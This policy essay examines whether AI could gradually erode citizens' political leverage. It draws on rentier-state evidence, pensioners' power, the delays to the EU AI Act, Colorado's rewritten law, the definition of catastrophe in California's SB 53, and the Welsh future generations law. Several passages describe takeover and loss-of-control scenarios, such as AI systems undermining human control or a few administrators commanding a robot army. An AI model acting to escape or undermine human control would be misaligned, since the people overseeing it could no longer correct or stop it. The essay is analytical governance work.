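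Jacobs suggests that money is easier to shift between groups than scarce things with no substitute, such as clean air. By that reasoning, governments could shift the burden of lost wages fairly easily, but a loss of influence might be harder to pass on. If officials no longer understood the software that ran the tax system, business owners could not escape the problem by making pensioners bear it. This gives powerful groups a reason to invest in keeping public institutions under human control, but only if they believe they would lose influence along with everyone else. A shareholder who expects to keep control of the company and the software does not have this reason to invest.

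### Leaving the bargain

Companies can also escape a burden by moving, a possibility Jacobs' pension cases do not test. Business groups in 1977 had to bargain with labour partly because most employers could not take their American workers elsewhere. AI companies can more easily serve their customers from abroad.

Suppose a country requires an insurer to have people check its software's decisions, at a cost of 30 million crowns a year. The insurer could move the work abroad for 12 million a year. Moving would save it 18 million a year if the rule covered only decisions made inside the country, but nothing if the rule covered every decision about a resident's claim, wherever it was made. Governments can therefore limit this kind of avoidance by regulating what companies sell to residents, although they may find it hard to inspect work done abroad.

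A company's threat to leave may still discourage a government from acting, especially if ministers cannot tell whether the company means it. A national rule would remove the incentive to move between American states. This is the best argument for preemption as a way to support long-term policy investment, but it holds only if the national rule is strict enough to replace the state rules it overrides.

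When a burden is shifted from one country to another, the people who would lose usually cannot veto it. Suppose companies in one country sell AI services that replace office workers in another. The first country taxes the profits, while the second loses income tax and has to support its unemployed. The second country's government has no vote in the first country's parliament, so it cannot force a bargain as labour and business did with each other in Washington. It can tax the services or block them. A country with a large market could use that threat to demand a share of the profits. If a small country tried this, the companies might stop selling there, and its exporters might lose business to competitors that still used the software.

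## Whether losing economic importance would cost citizens their political leverage

Political leverage is the ability to make a government act by giving or withholding something it needs, and AI could reduce how much governments need from ordinary people. Campaigners who fail to win a pension reform can usually try again after the next election with about as much power as before, but a public losing influence to AI may be weaker at each attempt.

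### What a state needs from its people

Kulveit and colleagues write that citizens contribute to the state by paying taxes, serving in the army and police, and doing the work of the legal system. AI could replace all three contributions while also making the state more capable.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that if someone announced on the radio today that he was the new president, people could phone soldiers they know to find out whether the army supports him. If a few people with administrator access controlled a robot army, nobody could check this way, and the plotters would have no soldiers to persuade. The researcher Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in a separate interview that automating jobs in ministries and courts could similarly remove many of the civilian staff who would otherwise oppose an illegal seizure of power.

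Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) draws on a different explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites share power when they fear a revolt. Because the threat is temporary, people have no reason to believe promises made under it unless elites build them into institutions such as the right to vote. On this account, people won voting rights so that their gains would outlast their leverage. But *Crisis without Collapse* adds that redistribution continues only as long as people keep doing the political work that sustains it.

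### What oil wealth has done to democracy

Rentier states already depend very little on their citizens' work, because they get most of their income from a natural resource, usually oil, rather than from taxing their people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI would put other governments in the same position. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people earn them money and affect whether they stay in power. AI that could do most jobs would remove the first reason. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and people have to extract it.

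Rentier states differ in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country was very poor in the 1970s, then spent decades under a single autocrat, and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty. *Position* is therefore wrong to cite Oman as a country where most citizens live in abject poverty.

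Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. People can receive much better public services while having little say in how their country is run, as in Oman.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. The most consistent finding in this research is that oil helps dictatorships survive. At the time of the review, no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become a democracy since 1960. Among studies of existing democracies, some found that oil made them more stable, others found no such benefit, and a few found that it contributed to their breakdown in poorer countries.

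One explanation is that taxpayers demand more from their governments, an idea scholars of the Middle East summed up as "no representation without taxation". In a field experiment in Indonesia's Blora district, people monitored officials more closely after a treatment about taxation, but not after one about windfall income. If this holds for AI revenue, citizens who no longer paid tax might monitor their governments less closely, even if they kept every legal right to monitor them.

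The oil findings are disputed. When Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and controlled for lasting differences between countries, the link between oil and dictatorship disappeared or even reversed. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil began to protect dictatorships only after governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and could keep most of the money. When Ross and Andersen allowed for a different effect after 1980, the link reappeared in Haber and Menaldo's data. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped new democracies elsewhere.

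The evidence is fairly reassuring for countries that are already democratic. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that had not. Most became less democratic in the long run than their comparison group, but countries that started out highly democratic did not. Masi et al. (2024) found that income from concentrated resources weakened governments' ability to raise taxes, except where institutions constrained the executive. According to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*, a recent and very large oil discovery in Guyana has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics.

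Norway is the best-known success. It had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Hadshar suggests that Norway may also have succeeded because it depends less on oil, which supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue, compared with about 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Dependence on resource revenue cannot be the whole explanation, because the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets only about a third of its revenue from mining and is one of the world's poorest countries. But no established democracy in these comparisons has relied almost entirely on money its citizens did not earn, which is the situation Hadshar fears.

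Elections can also continue while government gets worse. Ross describes research on Brazilian municipalities that received extra federal money, which cost local residents nothing in tax. A 10 per cent increase in these transfers raised the corruption found in random audits by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the candidates for mayor were less educated.

The comparison with oil also assumes that governments will collect the profits from AI. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where most countries tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises economic output by 12 per cent but increases government deficits, because income moves from wages to more lightly taxed capital. The fiscal pressure is worse if foreigners own the new machines, since much of the income then escapes local taxes. A European government in this position might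 have to cut services, but it would still depend on its taxpayers, unlike a Gulf monarchy funded by oil.

### The power of pensioners

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep political power without being economically useful. Most of them do no paid work and hardly any could serve as soldiers, yet few politicians dare to cut their benefits. An article in The Political Quarterly argues that ageing populations push governments to spend less on education and families and more on policies that do little for growth. A government that cared only about its return on investment would shift spending towards education and families instead.

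Pensioners have this power partly because the law gives everyone a vote, whether or not they work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep their power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Hadshar agrees that a country like the United States is unlikely to take the vote away, but worries that elections could matter less. Small groups within the parties might choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems made by large technology companies. The candidates would then compete to offer the most generous benefits, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment. Sahoo predicts a similar outcome, in which people keep their formal authority but lose real power. Large pension budgets are not evidence against this outcome, because voters in Hadshar's scenario would also receive generous benefits.

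The law also needs people to uphold it. Officials have to count votes honestly, judges have to rule against the government when it breaks the law, and soldiers have to refuse to keep a defeated president in office. Pensioners' votes are safe partly because other people still do these jobs.

Pensioners' power also rests on money and organisation. In *Why we need to break the grip of 'oldigarchy'*, Moyn (2026) argues that older Americans control much of the country's wealth as well as its politics. A 30-year-old who had never found a job would have a vote and plenty of free time, but probably no house or savings. People without work might still organise very well. Duvenaud expects many of them to become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a higher basic income would be their only way to get ahead. But he thinks this pressure would make politics unstable and give governments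 a reason to weaken their citizens.

Finally, pensioners have allies among workers, who have elderly parents and expect to draw a pension themselves. Workers can defend pensions by striking as well as voting. If AI replaced nearly all of them, they would lose the power to strike but could still vote. Almost every voter would then depend on dividends or public money, and a party that threatened to cut benefits would have trouble winning any election. As long as elections still decided who governed, voters might even gain influence over the government.

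Unlike pensioners, migrant workers in the Gulf do a great deal of the work but have very few rights, probably because employers can easily replace them and governments can send them home. Being needed as a group has not given them much leverage, which suggests that legal rights have a large effect apart from economic importance.

On this evidence, voters in an established democracy would probably keep their leverage for longer than unions would. A strike loses its force as soon as an employer can run the business without the strikers, whereas votes lose theirs only if somebody corrupts elections or moves important decisions out of voters' reach. As a replacement for the strike, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. People could then withhold computing power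 as workers now withhold labour, provided the government could not override the keys.

### The cost of waiting while leverage falls

Waiting for better evidence is often sensible when a policy might turn out to be unnecessary. But if citizens' political leverage is falling, those who want the policy may be unable to get it adopted by the time the evidence arrives.

Suppose citizens of the hypothetical country can campaign for a policy investment either now or in the next parliamentary term. The investment costs 10 billion crowns (C) and prevents a loss of 30 billion (B) if the danger is real. They put the probability of that (q) at 50 per cent, and will know for certain by the next term. They can afford only one campaign, and its chance of success is p₁ now and p₂ later. The expected gains are:

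- Campaigning now: p₁ × (qB − C)
- Waiting: p₂ × q × (B − C)

If citizens win the investment now, it is worth 5 billion on average, because they pay for it whether or not the danger is real. If they wait, they campaign only if the danger is real, so a campaign that was certain to succeed would be worth 10 billion on average. Their chance of success now is 60 per cent, so the choice between campaigning now and waiting depends on how far that chance would fall in the meantime.

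| Chance of success later | Gain from campaigning now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| 40% | 3 billion | 4 billion |
| 30% | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| 20% | 3 billion | 2 billion |

For an ordinary problem (the first row), waiting is worth twice as much as acting, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of success has fallen by half. If the chance fell by a tenth each year, waiting would be worthwhile only if the evidence arrived within six years, or within three if the chance fell by a fifth each year.

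People who are more worried have less reason to wait. Someone who thought the danger 80 per cent likely would campaign now if the chance of success were going to fall below 52.5 per cent. But someone who thought it only 30 per cent likely would be worse off on average if the campaign succeeded now, even if their leverage were falling, because the investment would cost 10 billion and save an average of 9 billion.

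That doubter would still gain from protecting people's ability to act later. If the chance of success would otherwise fall from 60 to 20 per cent, a measure that kept it at 60 would be worth 2.4 billion to her. It would be worth 3 billion to someone who thought the danger 50 per cent likely, because that person could wait and gain 6 billion rather than campaign now and gain 3 billion. People who disagree about AI could therefore support the same inexpensive protection for elections, courts or the right to strike.

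A later government could also cancel a policy that citizens won early. In the example, if there were a 40 per cent chance of this happening after citizens had paid for the investment, campaigning now would have an expected loss of 0.6 billion. A policy won later could be cancelled too, but citizens would know by then that they needed it. Falling leverage therefore favours early action mainly when the policy would be hard to reverse.

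The chance of success might also rise for a while. Hadshar points out that manual work may become more valuable before AI and robots can do it, giving some workers more leverage than they have now. Voters who had ignored a forecast could change their minds once they see harm. Duvenaud expects AI to improve people's ability to coordinate and also expects their influence to decline, but is unsure which will happen first.

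### What would show that leverage is holding

Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. If AI took over much more work and that share barely changed, governments would probably still depend on taxing people. A large rise would be harder to interpret, since Norway gets a much larger share of its revenue from oil and remains democratic.

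Rising wages would not necessarily show that citizens were keeping their leverage, because workers could become richer while employers came to depend on them less. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that, in a competitive economy, further automation can raise average wages while reducing the share of income that goes to workers. The paper estimates that further automation would have both effects now.

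Strikes would be a more direct test. If unions in heavily automated industries continued to win about as much from strikes as similar unions elsewhere, their members would still have something employers needed. Governments could run a similar test by checking whether a tax office or police force could operate for a week without its human staff. If it could not, those staff could still obstruct an illegal order.

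The most convincing evidence that citizens can keep their political leverage after losing economic importance would come from a country where AI companies paid much of the tax and many voters had no work. Its parliament would still have to restrict those companies against their wishes because voters demanded it. The defeat of some candidates backed by AI money in 2026 is only weak evidence, because most working-age voters still had jobs.

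## Whether governments are discounting slow AI risk

A government can only discount a harm it recognises. If ministers have never heard of gradual disempowerment, or have considered the argument and found it weak, their inaction is not evidence of how much weight they give the future. Anyone who accuses governments of irrational discounting therefore has to show what officials believe as well as what they do.

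Super wicked problem theory was not written with AI in mind, but it implies three predictions that the record could contradict:

1. Officials acknowledge that people may gradually lose influence and that this would be serious, yet do little to prevent it.
2. Legislators set obligations for a later date and postpone them as the date approaches, because the costs are about to arrive.
3. Governments do more about sudden harms than about slow harms of similar size.

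Each pattern could have other causes. A government that showed all three towards the same harm would be much harder to excuse.

### What officials have acknowledged

In 2023 governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for a regular scientific review of AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, came out in February, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It is better evidence of what experts have told those governments than of what the governments believe, because it does not represent their views.

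One chapter covers risks to human autonomy, which Bengio and colleagues define as a person's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. They cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Bengio and colleagues also consider whether such individual losses could accumulate across the economy, politics and society until they did wider damage. They call this possibility "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods for detecting it.

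Their chapter on loss of control covers only "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine human control. A footnote excludes "passive" ones, in which people lose control by relying too much on AI. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped introduce the idea of gradual disempowerment, were among the writers, so the brief treatment is more likely due to the thin evidence than to unfamiliarity with the idea.

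In a foreword, Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw listed human autonomy and concentration of power among AI's wider impacts. British minister Kanishka Narayan's foreword mentioned neither and looked forward to "security, opportunity and growth". The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has one section on democracy and another that covers autonomy. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes current discussion of catastrophic risk as focused on scenarios such as loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception and self-replication.

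A minister can include autonomy in a list without accepting that people will probably lose their influence, or that this loss would be a disaster. These documents therefore give little support to the first prediction. Governments' inaction on gradual disempowerment is at least as consistent with disbelief as with discounting.

The accusation that governments are discounting AI risk is easier to make about narrower harms. There is good evidence for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it properly. Bengio and colleagues mention a cheap precaution called a "reliance drill", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. A ministry that knew about automation bias, automated its benefit decisions and never ran such a test would be neglecting a harm it recognised.

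### Europe's postponed obligations

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, with its obligations due to apply in stages. Its strictest rules for permitted uses cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These rules are therefore among the EU's most relevant protections for human influence, although legislators wrote them mainly to protect safety and fundamental rights.

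The EU AI Act's rules for standalone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both, according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

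| Rules | Original date | Current date | Change in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Core requirements kept |
| EU, high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Core requirements kept |
| Colorado, AI in important decisions | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Narrower law replaced the original |

This looks a lot like the smoker's broken promise. Legislators chose a date, kept the obligation and moved the date just before it arrived.

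The official explanation is that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to produce standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company can comply without a standard, but it then loses the legal presumption that it has met the requirements.

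The missing standards are a real obstacle, but they do not rule out procrastination. People who procrastinate tend to be too optimistic about how soon they will be ready. Politicians were clearly concerned about cost too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters of the Omnibus spoke of "burden reduction" and of protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo considers the high-risk rules excessive and complains that Brussels only gave itself more time. If so, the rules will look about as expensive in late 2027 as in 2026.

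The EU postponed only some of the AI Act's rules. The existing bans on certain AI practices and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models stayed in force, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains, and most transparency rules applied from August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

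The same law delayed broad protections by a year or more and banned two vivid harms with identifiable victims within about four months, as a theory based on visibility would predict. But the bans were also easier to write and cost legitimate businesses very little, so they do not show how legislators would treat a slow harm that was equally cheap to prevent.

The December 2027 deadline will be a better test. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the rules again, the second delay will need another explanation. If the rules apply on time, the missing standards will look like the main cause of the first delay.

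### Colorado's rewritten law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by software) in decisions about areas like jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

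Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators could not agree on changes to the law during their regular 2025 session, and in a special session later that year agreed only to delay its effective date to June 2026. A working group then tried to reach a compromise. In April 2026 a federal court suspended enforcement, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit arguing that the law was unconstitutional, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026).

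Colorado's Governor Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that it had broad support from both parties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and covers only automated technology used in important decisions, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also removes the requirements for risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments.

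Colorado's 2025 delay fits the postponement cycle fairly well, because waiting was the only thing legislators could agree on. The 2026 replacement fits it badly, because a present-biased government keeps its plan and moves the date, while Colorado dropped the law's main duty altogether. Polis had also never fully supported the original law, so he was not going back on a sincere promise.

Colorado also had other reasons to retreat. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. The court case also made the law's future uncertain. Discrimination is a poor proxy for gradual disempowerment, since it harms a rejected applicant immediately. Colorado's experience shows that AI obligations can be delayed and narrowed before they take effect, but it is weak evidence of how governments value the distant future.

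### Why a slow loss would not count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires leading AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has three parts:

- **Size:** the model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property.
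- **Timing:** the harm must arise from "a single incident".
- **Cause:** the model must help to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

Gradual disempowerment does not meet the criteria for timing and cause, and probably not the one for size. Lost influence is not an injury or property damage, and wages people never earn would be hard to count as lost property.

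The single-incident rule excludes accumulating harm even when the total is just as large. The definition covers the risk of an AI system carrying out one cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of property. If the system instead carried out 1,100 unrelated attacks over ten years, each destroying $1 million, the total damage would be the same but none would qualify.

An earlier draft might have covered some of these cases. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a version that included harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though its threshold was 100 people rather than 50. That wording could have covered a series of connected attacks, but not thousands of employers separately deciding to replace their staff.

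The single-incident rule has sensible reasons behind it. One huge loss can overwhelm hospitals and insurers that could cope with the same damage spread over a decade, and a developer can investigate an incident more easily than a social trend. California's legislators also gave no sign that they had considered slow disempowerment and dismissed it. The dangers they named in the law were hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

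But the definition affects what California will learn about AI risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and from 2027 the state's emergency office will publish a yearly summary. Nobody has to report whether officials can still do their jobs without AI, so after ten years California could have a detailed record of sudden failures but hardly any information about slow ones.

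Starting in 2027, the law requires a yearly review of which models and developers count as "frontier". The review doesn't cover what counts as a catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to reconsider that definition themselves.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, leaves more room for slow harms. Developers who follow its section on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, must always assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition does not obviously cover a society that could switch off its AI but could no longer run a tax office without it.

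Developers who follow the code must also look for other risks to society, and its examples include concentration of power and threats to democratic processes. Gradual disempowerment has several of the features the code uses to identify a systemic risk, since the harm could spread as more people used a model, set off other harms and be difficult to reverse. It is a poor fit for two others, which are that a risk materialises rapidly and that a small number of actors or events can trigger it. These are only contributing features, so a slow risk can still qualify. However, the risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and people could also lose influence through years of ordinary automation.

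The code therefore allows developers to take slow disempowerment seriously but does not clearly require them to. It is also addressed to the companies that make models, while the hospitals, banks and ministries that use them make many of the important decisions.

| Document | Sudden harms | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covers large single incidents with specified causes | Excluded |
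| EU code of practice | Always requires assessment of four risks | Developers may identify it as a further risk |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Covers misuse and active loss of control in detail | Mentions it briefly as highly speculative |

The record supports part of the third prediction. SB 53 gives much more attention to sudden catastrophes than to slow harms, and the specific dangers named in the EU code fit sudden catastrophes better. But the prediction is about harms of similar size, and nobody has a credible estimate of how large a slow loss of influence would be. A government could reasonably start with a biological attack because it understands that danger better.

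### Five other explanations

Officials may not have heard of the risk. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody at the European AI Office responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit. If ignorance is the problem, officials who receive a good briefing should start asking questions, commissioning research or changing their plans. If they understand the briefing, agree with it and still do nothing, ignorance doesn't explain their inaction.

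Other governments may have heard the argument for acting on slow AI risk and doubt it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A government that doubts the risk but cares about the long term should at least be willing to pay for better evidence.

Suppose a programme costs 10 billion crowns now and would prevent a future loss of 60 billion if a certain danger is real, and an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is. Leaving aside yearly discounting, the programme's expected benefit is 6 billion, which is 4 billion less than its cost, so she rejects it. But a study that settled the question in time would be worth up to 5 billion to her (0.1 × 50 billion), because she could then pay for the programme only if the danger was real.

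An official who counted future benefits at less than a sixth of their value would not fund the study, because even proof would not persuade him to act. An official with milder present bias might fund it and then stall, because acting next year would still look better than acting now. A government's response to the evidence therefore reveals more about how much it discounts the future than whether it asked for the evidence.

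A government might also acknowledge the risk but think the benefits of AI are larger. This would be an ordinary trade-off if it treated future gains and harms alike, and its own forecasts could show whether it did. For example, a finance ministry that counted economic growth from AI in 2045 could not justify ignoring harms expected that year by saying that 2045 was too far away. It might have better evidence for the growth, but it would need to show that.

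Fear of falling behind is another plausible motive, given the talk of competitiveness in Brussels and the warnings about companies avoiding Colorado. A government that held back for this reason should be willing to act if its rivals did too, and should be working towards an agreement with them. It should also be more careful where it faces little foreign competition, for example by keeping enough trained staff in its tax office to check the software. If governments neglect human oversight in their own offices as much as they do in industry, competition explains only part of their inaction. Tight budgets could explain some of the rest.

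Finally, governments may be delaying because the rules were badly drafted, in which case they would be expected to repair the rules and then enforce them. Colorado has replaced its law and the EU is waiting for standards, so both can still show that they needed time to get the details right. Repeated delays after the repairs would suggest discounting, although pressure from companies or fear of voters could also cause them.

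### When governments have paid early

Some governments have accepted costs before an AI harm was certain, which suggests they don't always discount the future. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulations to enforce, but it recruited experts from leading AI companies by paying much more than government normally does, as the EU code's drafters pointed out. Its work helps Britain prepare for dangers that may never arrive, though many of them would be sudden.

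The EU's AI Act is a larger example of early action. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Its first bans applied on schedule in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. Developers now have to pay for risk assessments before any catastrophe has happened, and the code of practice invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

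Legislators have also taken an interest in at least one slow-building harm. By October 2025, some American states were considering bills on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support (ZwillGen, 2025). Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on these products as early and mixed, with some studies linking heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence. But press reports had already connected chatbots with individual suicides, which gave legislators identifiable victims that gradual disempowerment lacks.

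A closer counter-example would be a government that, before anything had gone wrong, paid to keep enough trained staff to run an automated service by hand. Public bodies in Wales have had a legal duty to consider future generations since 2016, so their use of AI is a good place to look for one.

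## What the Welsh future generations law has achieved

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to meet people's needs today without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. It was the first law of its kind in the world, and its duties took effect in 2016. It also created a future-generations institution, a public body or office whose job is to represent the interests of future people. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd (Welsh Parliament), reviewed the law's first ten years. It praised the law's ambition but concluded that public bodies had been slow to put it into practice.

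### How the Act works

The Act sets seven goals: a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, with cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. Each public body must set objectives that contribute to these goals, take steps to meet them, and follow five "ways of working" as it does so. The Act does not mention AI, but a council that wanted software to assess applications for social housing could apply the five ways like this:

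| Way of working | What it involves | A question about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Balancing present needs against later ones | Could the council still assess applications itself in twenty years? |
| Prevention | Stopping problems from starting or getting worse | Should it keep training assessors before their skills fade? |
| Integration | Considering effects on other goals and other bodies | Would wrong refusals make more people ill and burden the health service? |
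| Collaboration | Working with others | Could neighbouring councils share a team of trained assessors? |
| Involvement | Including the people a decision affects | What do tenants and housing staff think? |

The Act sets out what public bodies must consider but mostly leaves the decision to them, so a council that asked all five questions could still buy the software and dismiss its assessors.

The Act binds 55 public bodies, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). They include the Welsh ministers, councils, health boards, national park authorities and the National Library. The Act does not cover private companies or charities, even charities that deliver public services. In each area the council, health board, fire service and environmental regulator also sit on a Public Services Board, which writes a joint plan but cannot hold money or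 employ staff.

The Auditor General for Wales examines whether public bodies followed the five ways of working when they set their objectives and took steps to meet them. The Future Generations Commissioner, currently Derek Walker, gives advice and monitors whether public bodies are meeting their objectives. Walker's office deals with about 800 requests for advice a year. The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

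The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to formally review how well a public body takes account of the long-term effects of its work. The body must take part, provide evidence and respond to the commissioner's recommendations, but it need not carry them out. Walker told the committee that his post was the weakest type of commissioner in Wales. The Welsh Language Commissioner, by contrast, can set legal standards and check that public bodies meet them.

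By March 2026 commissioners had used their section 20 review power only twice, both times under Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe. The second review looked at how the Welsh Government applied the Act (Future Generations Wales, *Section 20 Review 2022*). Walker announced a third, on energy policy, in July 2026 (Business News Wales, *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet*, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much these reviews achieve. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that it was unclear whether they had changed anything, but Howe said that threatening a review had sometimes been enough to make a public body act. Reviews are also expensive. New accounting rules stop the commissioner from building up reserves to pay for them, so he may need funding from ministers to investigate them.

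### The cancelled motorway

The decision most often associated with the Act is the 2019 cancellation of the M4 relief road, a planned stretch of motorway around Newport. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, cancelled it on cost and environmental grounds (Black, 2026, *A U-turn too far*). His government then set up a commission to look for alternatives, and the commission recommended better public transport.

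The environmental reasons fit the Act well, but a government short of money might have dropped an expensive road anyway. Several witnesses, including Howe, who was commissioner in 2019, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that it was difficult to prove the Act had caused any particular decision. The M4 case shows at most that the Act may have given ministers another reason for a decision they could also justify on cost.

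The cancellation is an odd example of policy investment. It partly fits, because drivers went on losing time in traffic while future generations may benefit from lower emissions, but the government also saved a large amount of public money straight away. A tax rise or a permanent training budget would be a harder test of the Act, because the costs would come before the benefits.

Seven years later, Labour, the party that cancelled the road, is in opposition, and in October 2026 it called for work on a relief road to begin (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). This is roughly what Furusawa and Lai's model of procrastination would predict, since a party in opposition has less reason to worry about the cost.

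The Plaid Cymru government that took office after the May 2026 election has ruled out the old route. But it has started an 18-month study of road improvements, according to Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* (2026). The options could include a new motorway or larger tunnels, as Ames (2026) points out in *In search of the least best solution*. Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards", according to Price (2026) in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. He could follow up with a section 20 review, but he has no power to stop the ministers.

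### Why prevention keeps losing

In April 2025 the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, reported that the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning. But he found that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration, and he concluded that it was not driving change across the whole system as intended. He thought the health service had particularly far to go. According to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), he also found that public bodies still had much to do to apply the Act to workforce and financial planning. A public body would use workforce planning to decide how many people to keep who can do the work without AI.

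The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee reached similar conclusions in March 2026. It found pockets of good practice but little change across the system, and most of the nearly 350 members of the public who took part in its inquiry knew little about the Act. Councils complained about paperwork, and the Vale of Glamorgan said preparing an assessment and a plan took up nearly half of each five-year cycle. The association representing Welsh councils said people often ignored the resulting reports. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which public bodies adopt the Act's language while continuing to undermine its aims.

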